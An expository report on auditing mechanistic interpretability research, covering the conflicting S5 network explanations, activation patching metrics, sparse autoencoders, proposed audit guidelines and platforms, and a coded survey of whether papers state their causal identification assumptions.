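# Auditing published interpretability experiments

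## What an interpretability study claims and what an audit checks

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that explains a network's behaviour by its internal components and what they compute. Researchers have begun to use such explanations to steer models, detect hallucinations and look for hidden objectives in AI systems, so people outside the field have reason to ask how far they can trust the research. One way to find out is an audit, which is a systematic check of a finished study against criteria that the auditor fixes in advance, with a recorded reason for each verdict. Each criterion is a single requirement that the study can meet, fail or be exempt from.

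### Two explanations of the same network

Even a very small network can be hard to explain. Two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of one that takes two reorderings of five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and combining any two gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of combining rule a group, and this group is called S5. The network has one layer of 128 neurons between input and output. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. There are only 14,400 possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can test them all, which nobody can do with a language model.

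Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks do matrix algebra. Every group has *representations*. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that the product of two elements' matrices is the matrix for their combination. In their account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its inputs a and b and multiplies them in the hidden layer. It scores every candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer.

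Four lines of evidence supported the theory. Two of the group's representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores and almost all of the weights that encode the inputs. In the 119 neurons tied to the larger representation, the matrices for a, for b and for their product explained 88% of the variance. Ablation, which means deleting a component to see the effect, also gave the predicted results. Deleting the product matrices of the larger representation raised the network's error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while deleting what the theory counted as noise did not raise it.

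In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the set-up, trained 128 networks on S5 and another 100 on the reorderings of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's response to an input took only a few distinct values, depending on which block of the group, called a *coset*, the input belonged to. One coset, for example, holds every reordering that sends 1 to 5. A neuron tied to that coset receives a summed input of zero exactly when the answer is in the coset, so whenever the neuron fires, the answer must be outside it. Twenty-five such cosets are enough to identify each of the 120 answers.

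Over 99.2% of the neurons passed Stander and colleagues' test for this pattern, and deleting the ones that failed left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Swapping the encodings of the left and right inputs cut accuracy to 1%. Flipping the sign of one encoding cut it to zero, while flipping both left it at 100%. Replacing each neuron's cut-off at zero with an absolute value reduced the error, which they thought the matrix account could not predict. They judged most of the earlier evidence to be equally consistent with cosets. They could not find the rest, in particular any sign of matrix multiplication beyond the simplest representation, where each matrix is 1 or −1.

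Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the same task and architecture and found that both earlier papers had described something real. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and a neuron that reads off one direction of those vectors automatically shows the coset pattern. For the input weights of a single neuron, the description by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues is logically equivalent to the two earlier ones combined. The earlier papers did not fully explain how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues left the multiplication step as a black box, and Stander and colleagues did not specify what a neuron outputs when the answer lies outside its block.

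To test this, Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation and their own explanation into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation should yield a high guarantee quickly. They ran both programs on 100 newly trained S5 networks. The coset program's guarantee was 0% for every network. Their own program guaranteed close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the rest, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. They claim to understand only about half of their networks, and they concede that a poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires some pessimistic choices.

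Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with this case. They want the field to develop written guidelines for audits, and they describe the two earlier papers as partly correct but not comparable because of their experimental methodology. Wu and colleagues, who kept the task and architecture of both papers, reached a slightly different diagnosis: neither explanation covered the whole computation.

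An auditor with only the paper by Chughtai and colleagues could have seen a fair amount of this, because they reported the gaps themselves. They could not explain about 12% of the variance in the main group of neurons, and offered only the hypothesis that it was a side effect of multiplying with this type of neuron. They also reported that across 50 training runs the networks learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another of the same size, which their theory did not predict. Wu and colleagues later traced this to circuit size, since the smallest complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other. An auditor could have recorded the multiplication step as not established. But nothing in the paper pointed to cosets, and finding them would have been new research.

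The visible weakness in Stander and colleagues' study was a missing control. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Those numbers form a group with no smaller groups inside it from which to build cosets, so the coset explanation cannot be true there. The results still followed the same pattern: accuracy was 3.85% after the swap, zero after one sign flip and 99.69% after both, and the error was lower with the absolute value. So the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak support for it. This kind of control is a *null baseline*, the same analysis run where there should be nothing to find. An auditor could have asked for one without knowing the right answer, although thinking of this particular one took some algebra.

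### The methods and the claims they support

Language models are far larger than these networks, and researchers study them with a handful of standard methods. All of these methods work on *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it passes an input through its series of layers. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same after training.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. The components are often attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. A circuit supports a claim about location, namely that these parts, and not the rest of the model, produce the behaviour. A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely its behaviour matches the full model's.

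A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. An accurate probe supports the claim that the activations contain this information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

Another difficulty is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To address this, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rewrite the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. An SAE supports the claim that a given feature stands for a given concept. Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Position* that the more ambitious claim that these features are the model's own basic units also assumes that the dictionary is the true one, not one of many that would work.

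In *causal abstraction*, the researcher first writes down a simple algorithm with named variables and maps each variable to some part of the network's activations. The researcher then tests whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network. If it does, this supports the claim that the network computes its answer the way the algorithm does, at that level of description. One study in Lin and Liu's sample used the method to match Alpaca, a language model, to small causal models with two true-or-false variables.

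*Activation patching* copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Researchers use it to find circuits and to support claims that a component contributes causally to a behaviour. The meaning of a result depends on the details of the patching.

### Activation patching step by step

Lan and colleagues imagine a model that labels short patient descriptions as urgent or non-urgent. To find the components that detect signs of a heart attack, a researcher would proceed as follows.

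1. Run a *clean prompt*, such as a description of chest pressure and pain spreading down one arm, which the model labels urgent. Store the activation of every component.
2. Run a *corrupted prompt*, with the same grammar but with milder symptoms in place of the telling ones. Measure how strongly the model still favours the urgent label.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one component, k, overwrite the activation with the stored one from the clean run. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual.
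4. Measure again, and subtract.

With F for the chosen metric, the score of component k is

Δ(k) = F(corrupted prompt with k patched) − F(corrupted prompt).

A common choice for F is the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible answer before converting its output into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival answer, here urgent minus non-urgent. Suppose the corrupted prompt gives logits of 1.0 for urgent and 3.0 for non-urgent, a difference of −2.0. After patching, the logits are 2.5 and 2.0, a difference of 0.5. The component's score is the change in the difference, 0.5 − (−2.0) = 2.5.

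The probability of the urgent label depends on every other answer the model could give. If the logits are 2 for urgent, 3 for non-urgent and 4 for an unrelated word, urgent has a probability of about 9%. A patch that only lowers the unrelated word's logit to 0 raises that probability to about 26%, but the logit difference between urgent and non-urgent stays at −1.

The researcher repeats the procedure over many components and treats those with high scores as candidates for a circuit. A high score means that, for this pair of prompts, restoring this one activation moves the output back towards the clean answer. Other components could matter as much, and, as Lin and Liu note, the effect could have travelled along a parallel route that is normally dormant.

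### Audit, peer review, reproduction and replication

Peer review happens before publication and mainly produces a decision to accept or reject. Referees have considerable freedom in what they look for. ICML reasonably accepted both of the conflicting papers on group operations, one in 2023 and the other in 2024, since each was serious work. An auditor works after publication and applies the same criteria to every paper in the audit, so that someone who disagrees can contest a particular verdict.

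In this report, reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the same data and code, and replication means testing the same claim with new data, a new implementation or a new model. Usage varies. Lan and colleagues nearly reverse the terms, using "replication" for repeating the exact same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under varied conditions.

Either kind of repetition can be part of an audit, but neither is a substitute for one. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on addition modulo 53 and got the reported pattern again, even though the coset explanation had to be false for that network. An auditor who checked only whether the results replicated would have counted this as support for the coset explanation.

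### What an auditor can look at

The easiest thing to check is disclosure, meaning whether the authors state what a reader needs to judge the claim. Lin and Liu checked disclosure of the assumptions behind causal claims, and for their larger sample of 30 papers the coders worked only from abstracts and basic details such as title, venue and year. A disclosure check cannot go beyond what the authors wrote. Chughtai and colleagues would do well on one because they were open about their unexplained variance and their puzzle, even though their explanation was incomplete.

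An auditor can also ask whether the method suits the claim, that is, whether the conclusion would follow if the results were exactly as reported. The coset interventions fail this test, as would a patching study that relied on a misleading metric. The auditor can usually judge this from the paper alone, but must know the method well enough to think of another explanation for the same result.

An audit must separately check whether the code does what the paper says, and the group case offers two examples. Wu and colleagues found that the networks behind the coset paper contain a bias term, a constant added to each output score. The published explanation never mentions this term, which turned out to be large. The second example is the test for coset patterns. The formula printed by Stander and colleagues searches all subgroups of S5 for the one whose cosets best fit a neuron. One of these subgroups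 contains only the identity, the reordering that changes nothing. Each of its cosets has a single member, so they would fit any neuron perfectly. The program presumably leaves this subgroup out, since the reported result would otherwise be 100% and not 99.2%, but confirming this requires reading the code.

Checking whether a finding holds beyond its original setting takes the most work, because it requires new experiments. Authors sometimes do part of this themselves, as Chughtai and colleagues did when they repeated their analysis on seven groups and two architectures, with four training runs each. The outcome depends heavily on how much a paper claims. Wu and colleagues found both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern from the earlier papers in all the networks they examined, but their own, fuller explanation held for only about half.

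## Auditing against written guidelines for each method

Researchers who want to learn activation patching can read experienced practitioners' published advice on running experiments, or take ARENA, a public training course that teaches the main methods. There is nothing comparable for judging a finished patching study. Lan and colleagues want to close this gap with written guidelines, each made up of a criterion and instructions for applying it. Researchers would debate the guidelines in public and revise them as the methods change.

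### Why teaching materials are not enough

The argument for written guidelines starts with how sensitive the methods are. In a patching study, researchers choose corrupted prompts, a metric and a rule for trimming the circuit. Small changes in these choices can lead to very different conclusions about which components matter, each of which can look plausible. Experienced researchers often notice bad choices, but they do so informally, and there is no standard way to record what they looked for or compare it across studies. Lan and colleagues add that leading experts check their own work rigorously before publishing, but readers have no such assurance about the rest of the field.

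Even a good tutorial only partly helps an auditor, because it is written for someone still designing an experiment. It may recommend the logit difference, for instance, when the paper being audited used a different metric. The auditor needs to know whether that choice undermines the conclusion, what to recompute to find out, and what verdict to record if the data are missing. Guidelines that covered these points would also help peer reviewers from outside the field.

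Regulation provides another argument for written guidelines. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act calls for systems to be transparent enough that the people deploying them can interpret their output. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that if they deny credit because of someone's spending, they must identify the specific behaviour responsible. Lan and colleagues observe that such rules specify the outcome but not the method. If a company offered an interpretability study as its explanation, a regulator would have no agreed way to check it.

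Other fields have written standards. In 2001 biologists set out MIAME, a list of the minimum information that should accompany a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. GRADE is a framework for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and High Integrity C++ is a set of coding rules for software in cars and aircraft. Lan and colleagues base their confidence in guidelines on these precedents. The precedents show that a field can agree on such documents, but Lan and colleagues give no figures on whether any of the three made research or software more reliable.

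The guidelines for individual methods are still short. The table gives four of them. Steering, in the last row, means changing a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.

| Method | What can go wrong | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The authors mistake a correlation for a cause | They followed the probe with an intervention |
| Activation patching | A different corrupted prompt would have changed the result | They used several sets of prompts and tracked how the results varied |
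| Sparse autoencoders | A feature misses some cases of its concept because a more specific feature has absorbed them | They measured how many cases the feature catches, and used interventions to rule out absorption |
| Steering | The effect weakens on unfamiliar kinds of input | They tested it on varied benchmarks |

Lan and colleagues call these guidelines high-level and well known, and expect the field to develop more detailed ones. For circuits, they already go further and suggest four tests. The circuit should preserve the model's behaviour within a tolerance the researchers set beforehand. Disturbing the circuit should reproduce the effect, while disturbing the rest of the model should not. Every component should be necessary, and the explanation should still hold when the data changes. They do not propose values for the tolerances. The same appendix also contains advice such as a warning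 that models may not tend toward elegant algorithms. This may help someone form a hypothesis, but an auditor could not pass or fail a paper on it.

### Three principles for writing guidelines

Lan and colleagues want each guideline to state only what is essential to an experiment, and they want its supporters to be able to justify it with argument and evidence, so that nobody's personal preference becomes a rule. In their steering example, if past studies show that the right threshold for "steers well" varies from case to case, the guideline should not fix one. It should require authors to test on benchmarks that represent the intended use, and auditors should mark studies that skip this test as largely uncertain.

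They also don't want guidelines treated as proofs of correctness. A study can pass a checklist and still be wrong because the list may omit something important, and passing can make the study seem more rigorous than it is. An audit would therefore be one of several considerations in judging a study, though a failure can be decisive when it removes the support for the central claim.

The last principle is that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice, and that even then they should expect to change it.

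The first principle is hard to reconcile with two of their suggestions. One would require every confirmed claim to pass the circuit tests on data unlike the original. The other would require researchers to rerun published experiments with small changes, such as different starting weights. Both are good ideas, but they would add a lot of work to a minimum standard. The last principle also applies to their own proposals, including the steps below, which nobody has yet tried on a set of real papers.

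### Ten steps for auditing a patching study

Lan and colleagues' most detailed guideline is a list of steps for activation patching. The explanations here use their example of a model that labels patient descriptions as urgent or non-urgent.

1. **Define the behaviour and the hypothesis.** The auditor writes down what the model is supposed to do and how the authors think it does it. One version might be that the model labels a description urgent when it mentions chest pressure and arm pain, and that certain attention heads detect those symptoms.
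2. **Collect the materials.** These are the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics. Without them, a different result later on might only reflect a different version of something.
3. **Check the prompts.** They should be relevant to the behaviour, and the evaluation data should not leak information that makes the result look better than it is.
4. **Check the corruption.** Corrupted prompts should still resemble text that the model normally handles, and they should measurably change its output. If the output hardly moves, a patch has nothing to restore.
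5. **Check that the metric fits the hypothesis.** A claim that a component favours one answer over another calls for a metric that compares the two.
6. **Check that the patches fit the claim.** A study that patches whole layers cannot support a claim about a single attention head.
7. **Run the clean and corrupted prompts without any patch.** A gain of 2.5 in the logit difference is large if the two runs differ by 3, and small if they differ by 20.
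8. **Reproduce some of the results.** A subset is enough to confirm that the reported effect appears.
9. **Vary the set-up.** The auditor tries other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts to see whether the conclusion survives.
10. **Review the causal interpretation.** This includes looking for components that work against the behaviour or duplicate one another, and writing down limitations and recommendations.

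Steps 1, 5 and 6 need little more than a careful reading of the paper, while steps 7 to 9 need a working copy of the model and code. This order saves work, because an auditor who finds at step 5 that the metric does not fit the claim can ask the authors about it before running any computation.

The ten steps do not include a null baseline, although Lan and colleagues elsewhere recommend null baselines for interpretability studies in general. The baselines in step 7 are the ordinary clean and corrupted runs. An auditor using only this list would not be prompted to ask for a control like the one Wu and colleagues used against the coset explanation.

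### A study that passes everything except the metric

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented study of the heart-attack model. The researchers in it use patching and conclude that particular components do the reasoning that flags high-risk patients. Developers would like to rely on this conclusion because, if clinical guidance changed to cover atypical symptoms in women or diabetics, they could adjust only those components without retraining the whole model. But if the researchers had picked out the wrong components, the developers would be adjusting the wrong parts of a medical system.

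The auditors first define the behaviour and fix the versions of everything they will run. They read a sample of the prompts and confirm that the corruption makes the model miss urgent cases more often, as intended, while the text stays fluent. They then retrace the search for the components, starting with the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer reads and adds to, and narrowing to layers, heads and positions in the text. They find the effects where the paper reports them. Finally, they repeat the main experiments with new seeds and equivalent prompts on data they had set aside, and find effects of similar size.

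The study fails on its metric because the researchers measured success only by the probability of the urgent label. When the auditors recompute the results with the logit difference between urgent and non-urgent, several components that had looked important have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors conclude that the central claim does not hold and that clinicians cannot use the study yet. They ask the researchers to keep the rest of the design and repeat the experiment with a preregistered metric, which could be based on logits or on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

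In a constructed example, suppose that patching one of these components changes the model's output as follows.

| | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "non-urgent" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Logit difference, urgent minus non-urgent | −1.10 | −1.10 |

A language model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The total is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. That leaves

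logit(urgent) − logit(non-urgent) = ln( P(urgent) / P(non-urgent) ).

Before patching, the logit difference between urgent and non-urgent is ln(0.10/0.30), or about −1.10. After patching it is ln(0.20/0.60), which is the same. The component looks important when judged by probability, because restoring it doubles the chance of the urgent label. But non-urgent is still three times as likely as urgent. The patch moved probability from unrelated answers to the two labels without changing their ratio. Perhaps the component helps the model predict that a label should come next, which would be a real function but unrelated to detecting heart attacks.

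The logit difference can also fall when the probability of the correct label rises. If the patch had raised urgent to 0.15 and non-urgent to 0.75, the probability of urgent would still have risen by half, but the logit difference would have fallen to about −1.61, so the patch would have pushed the model further towards the wrong label.

All this applies only if the model can give answers other than urgent and non-urgent. If those were the only possible outputs, the probability of urgent would be 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit difference. The two metrics would then rise and fall together on any given prompt, and the flaw in the invented study could not arise in this form. An auditor should therefore check how the model gives its answer before failing a study for reporting probabilities.

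As with the coset interventions, repeating the experiment did not expose the flaw. This example demonstrates the full procedure less well, because the auditors never try a different way of corrupting the prompts (step 9) or look for redundant components (step 10). They also examine the metric only after reproducing the experiments, although they could have seen from the paper that the researchers relied on probability alone. They would still have had to recompute the results to learn whether this mattered.

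Lan and colleagues invented the study and chose its flaw, so they knew where it was. We cannot tell from this example how often real auditors would find such a flaw in a real paper, or mistakenly fail a sound one.

### Making and revising guidelines in public

Much of what researchers know about published studies never appears in a paper. Lan and colleagues give the example of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. A researcher retested the circuit with causal scrubbing and reported the result in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that are irrelevant according to an explanation and checks whether the behaviour survives. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit differences, a less favourable result than the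 original paper's measure had suggested. An auditor would want to know this but might never come across the comment.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would upload experiments to repositories with links to the code. The uploads would include failed replications, partial results and small corrections that nobody would publish as a paper. Researchers could comment on a single plot without reviewing the whole study.

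Guidelines would develop from these discussions. Suppose several researchers have found a test from study A useful for checking circuits. One opens a page proposing that auditors require the test, and links to the evidence. Someone else replies with a small experiment that exposes a serious flaw in study A, and a third person points to study B, which supports the objection. The page keeps the whole dispute, so an organisation that later wants to write an official standard can see why people favoured or opposed the test, and can follow the page for changes. Lan and colleagues prefer this to official editions, which they think would come out too slowly for such a young field.

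The platform would also record which claims depend on which. A user could link a claim to the experiment, plot or assumption that supports it, mark the link as weak or strong, and do the same for each of those supports. The chain would stop at assumptions that the people in the debate are willing to accept. If one of these assumptions turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as dubious and alert anyone following those claims. Researchers who disagree about what a claim depends on could keep separate versions of the record.

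In the group-operations case, a record for the coset explanation would have linked it to the swaps and sign flips that Stander and colleagues performed. After Wu and colleagues ran their control experiment, someone could have marked that link as weak. Anyone looking up the coset explanation would then have seen the problem without knowing about the later paper. But someone would still have had to run the control experiment.

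An open platform also needs a way to handle spam and uninformed comments. Lan and colleagues would let readers filter by votes or see only contributions from verified experts, whom the platform would vet roughly as conferences vet reviewers. Experts could stay anonymous to the public. Getting people to take part is harder, since checking other people's work brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues propose giving researchers credit through public portfolios of their reviews and contributions, which they could show to employers. This would only work if employers came to value such portfolios.

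### Scoring claims automatically

There are more claims than people could trace by hand, so Lan and colleagues also suggest some automation. One idea is to score claims with probabilistic soft logic, a system in which a statement's truth can take any value from 0 to 1 and weighted rules connect the statements. To judge whether a circuit is minimal, for example, the system would use how much performance drops when a researcher removes each connection to estimate how necessary that connection is and how close the whole circuit comes to being minimal. It would then convert the result into a grade from A to E.

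Lan and colleagues only sketch the grading system. They list the quantities and some of the grade thresholds but report no results from applying it to a study. They present the scores as suggestions for people to check. To find out whether an A is meaningful, someone would need circuits whose minimality is already known.

They built a simpler tool, a checklist for papers that claim to have found a minimal circuit. A language model reads a written explanation and judges whether it contains clear evidence on each of seven points, including whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, whether its parts are necessary, and whether the authors ran null baselines. The model is told to mark a point as failed if the evidence is missing or unclear.

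Lan and colleagues show one scorecard, for a toy explanation of the circuit that completes sentences with the right name. It has ten rows because they split one of the seven points in two and added two more. The tool passed the explanation on eight rows and failed it on two. The explanation did not cover runs with different random seeds. It also did not address ties in greedy pruning, which shrinks a circuit by repeatedly removing whichever component matters least. When two components matter equally little, the choice between them is arbitrary, and a different choice might lead to a different final circuit.

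Those two failures are specific enough for an author to act on. The eight ticks are less informative. One is for claiming to have found a minimal or sparse circuit, so any text that makes the claim gets it. More importantly, the tool reads only the text, so it can check whether authors state their evidence but not whether the evidence is real. A false sentence about a null baseline could get the same tick as a true one. The tool could not have found the large bias term that Stander and colleagues left out of their explanation, because their text doesn't mention it. The scorecard also gives no reasons for its verdicts, which authors need in order to contest them. A single toy example cannot show whether the tool would give the same answers twice, or whether an experienced researcher would agree with them.

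### What nobody has tried yet

Lan and colleagues say they have not gathered any users for the platform. They hope to test the idea later, possibly through surveys and workshops, and they describe the paper partly as an attempt to attract interest. They had a version of the proposal online in April 2026 and published the paper in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of the guidelines or a reply to the paper.

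The closest thing to a practical effort is Second Look Research, which replicates AI safety papers. Its founder set out the plan in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, before the group's first summer pilot, and doubted that a community of volunteers could be relied on. Open criticism works only if outsiders study a paper closely enough to confirm its findings or discover its limits, and if authors then accept valid criticism and correct their work. The founder thought the first condition was unrealistic and the second often was too. It may also be unfair to expect an author with 50 papers to answer every critique for years. Rewards for replications would not solve the problem either, because even a minimal replication can require thousands of dollars of compute.

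The group therefore planned to hire people, first as fellows and eventually full-time. The founder thought the community could contribute more by choosing which papers to replicate, perhaps by voting. The group's own criteria were how influential a paper is, how much other research depends on it, how likely it seems to fail to replicate, how much the work would cost and how recent the paper is.

This is a serious objection to the open platform but a much weaker one to written guidelines, which a paid team could also use. The team would rebuild each study from its description, compare the results and then look for further problems. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* lists some questions for that last stage: whether the claims survive a statistical test, whether the effect appears in only one family of models, whether the code reveals a limitation that the paper leaves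 out, and whether the authors implemented their baseline properly. These are effectively audit criteria, but they come without the instructions for applying them that Lan and colleagues want the field to write. The founder also warned that a replication is as open to doubt as the original paper, because a failure to replicate may be the replicators' own mistake. The group would ask the original authors for feedback and attach their comments where the two sides could not agree.

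It is unclear how much harm unchecked papers have done. A commenter on the plan asked for a case from the last five years in which an early replication would have saved other researchers significant effort. The founder was reluctant to criticise papers without a full replication, and offered an older case, a study of adversarial training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The study's authors had already admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading. The founder also said that senior researchers had privately described failures to replicate as a concern, and argued that a successful replication is useful too, because it shows other researchers what they can build on.

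Second Look Research's fellowship has produced at least one public replication. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* extended an earlier finding about language models' written reasoning to 11 models from six families and confirmed it. That study examines the text models produce, not their internal activations, and the group does not yet appear to have published a replication of an interpretability paper.

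## Auditing whether a study states its assumptions

In May 2026 Lin and Liu proposed a check that is narrower than the guidelines Lan and colleagues want and needs no code. The check requires authors who make a causal claim, for example that a circuit produces a behaviour, to state the conditions under which their experiment supports it. These conditions are called *identification assumptions*. The term comes from causal inference, where data identify an effect if the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it.

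Economists already expect each other to state and defend the assumptions behind causal claims. Someone who claims that a training programme raised wages has to argue that the people who enrolled were comparable to those who didn't, and that one person's training did not change another person's wages. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt only this habit, not the statistical methods of economics. Economists still dispute causal claims, but the habit gives critics stated assumptions to challenge.

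### Why a good score does not settle a causal claim

Interpretability researchers usually back a causal claim with a score, such as the faithfulness of a circuit or the size of a patching effect. Under the slogan "Validation is not identification," Lin and Liu argue that the score only describes what happened when the researchers intervened, and that the claim also needs a reason why that result points to this mechanism rather than another. They call giving the score in place of that reason *validation-metric substitution*.

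They list three assumptions for activation patching. *Circuit completeness* means that the chosen components account for every causal pathway behind the behaviour. *Pathway exclusivity* means that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. *Metric sufficiency* means that the metric captures the behaviour the claim is about. The invented heart-attack study violated the third assumption. A large effect cannot rule out any of these failures, since a patch can change the output as much through a dormant circuit as through the normal one.

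Claims about sparse autoencoders rest on four assumptions: the dictionary is the one the model uses and not just one of many that would fit, its features don't split into simpler ones, each feature stands for a single concept, and together the features cover everything that matters causally. Authors often report that turning up a feature changes the model's behaviour as expected. This shows that the feature is causally relevant, but it doesn't establish the first assumption, because another dictionary might have divided the same activations differently.

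Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, show why a low training error does not settle the matter. An autoencoder encodes an activation x as r(x) and decodes it with q, and training reduces the error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Now take any invertible function a that mixes the features together. Let a new encoder apply a⁻¹ after r, and let a new decoder apply a before q. The output is

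q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x)),

so the error is exactly the same. One dictionary might have separate features for speech and music while the other blends them. Training an SAE also rewards sparsity, which rules out many blends, but several sparse dictionaries can still do about equally well. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

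The best experimental support for the slogan comes from networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations. When they used causal abstraction to test two candidate algorithms, both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place. Nobody can list all the alternatives in a language model, so it is unknown how often this happens there. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that everyone needs a unique explanation, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any that works.

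The coset study is a good example of why studies should state their assumptions. If it had stated its assumption that a network without cosets would respond differently, the obvious next step would have been the control experiment that Wu and colleagues later ran.

### Five requirements, and one circuit

Lin and Liu turn their argument into five requirements for authors:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
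2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions in the main text. For each one, explain what it asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence there is for it.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could prove it false, an analysis of how the conclusions change if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
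5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Elsewhere they ask authors to test or stress only one core assumption. An auditor would have to know which version applies.

Lin and Liu apply the requirements to the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences with the right name, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Under these requirements, the abstract would state a causal claim based on activation patching. The main text would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task, patching activates no parallel circuit, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues would then test the first two. According to Lin and Liu, Makelov and colleagues later raised this worry about parallel pathways, and Wang and colleagues "never engaged with it".

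That is wrong, at least for attention heads. The circuit has 26 heads (Lin and Liu give the number as ten), and a few of them copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all of the copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They also noted that if a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either one is enough, each will look faithful on its own, although an explanation with only one of them leaves out half the mechanism.

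They therefore added a test of completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model. For any set K of components in the circuit, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example with two identical circuits, an explanation that includes only the first fails when K is that whole circuit, because nothing is left of the explanation but the model still does the task. The name circuit did well when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. They reported that their circuit failed the most challenging tests.

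Wang and colleagues tested the first assumption on the list and published an unfavourable result. They did not include a section listing their assumptions and explaining what remains of the claim if each one fails, which would have helped readers. The example also complicates the slogan slightly, because Lin and Liu count completeness both as a score that authors wrongly rely on and as an assumption they should state. When a score measures an assumption directly, a good result is evidence for that assumption.

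### Ten papers and a single coder

To find out how often papers state their assumptions, Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. One coder judged each paper on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Codes, with the number of papers |
|---|---|
| A. Causal claim in the abstract | Explicit, with its basis: 0. Explicit, without a basis: 2. Implicit: 8. Association only: 0 |
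| B. Assumptions in the main text | Dedicated section: 0. Partial discussion: 6. None: 4 |
| C. Falsifiability | A test that could prove the claim false: 0. Sensitivity analysis only: 3. Neither: 7 |
| D. Validation-metric substitution | Yes: 5. Partial: 3. No: 2 |

The hardest decision on dimension A was whether the word "causal" makes a claim or just names a method. The rule is to code the claim as implicit if an abstract mentions "causal interventions" as a technique, and as explicit if the authors write that they "causally identify" something. Treating any use of "causal" as an explicit claim could raise the number of explicit claims from two to five. It would not put any paper in the top category, because none of the abstracts gives a basis for its claim.

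The two papers with a "no" on dimension D are both about how validation scores can mislead. Lin and Liu take this to mean that researchers separate validation from identification only when the separation is their topic.

Lin and Liu released the coder's justification for every paper so that others can dispute individual codes. One disputable code is the "neither" given to Wang and colleagues on dimension C. They deliberately searched for the sets of heads that make their circuit look worst, which is at least a sensitivity analysis and arguably a test that could have proved their claim false. If it counts as such a test, the zero in the table becomes one.

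### Thirty papers and two coders

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers with the same rubric. The coders agreed much more on some dimensions than on others.

| Dimension | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Causal claim | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| B. Assumptions | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| C. Falsifiability | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| D. Substitution | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

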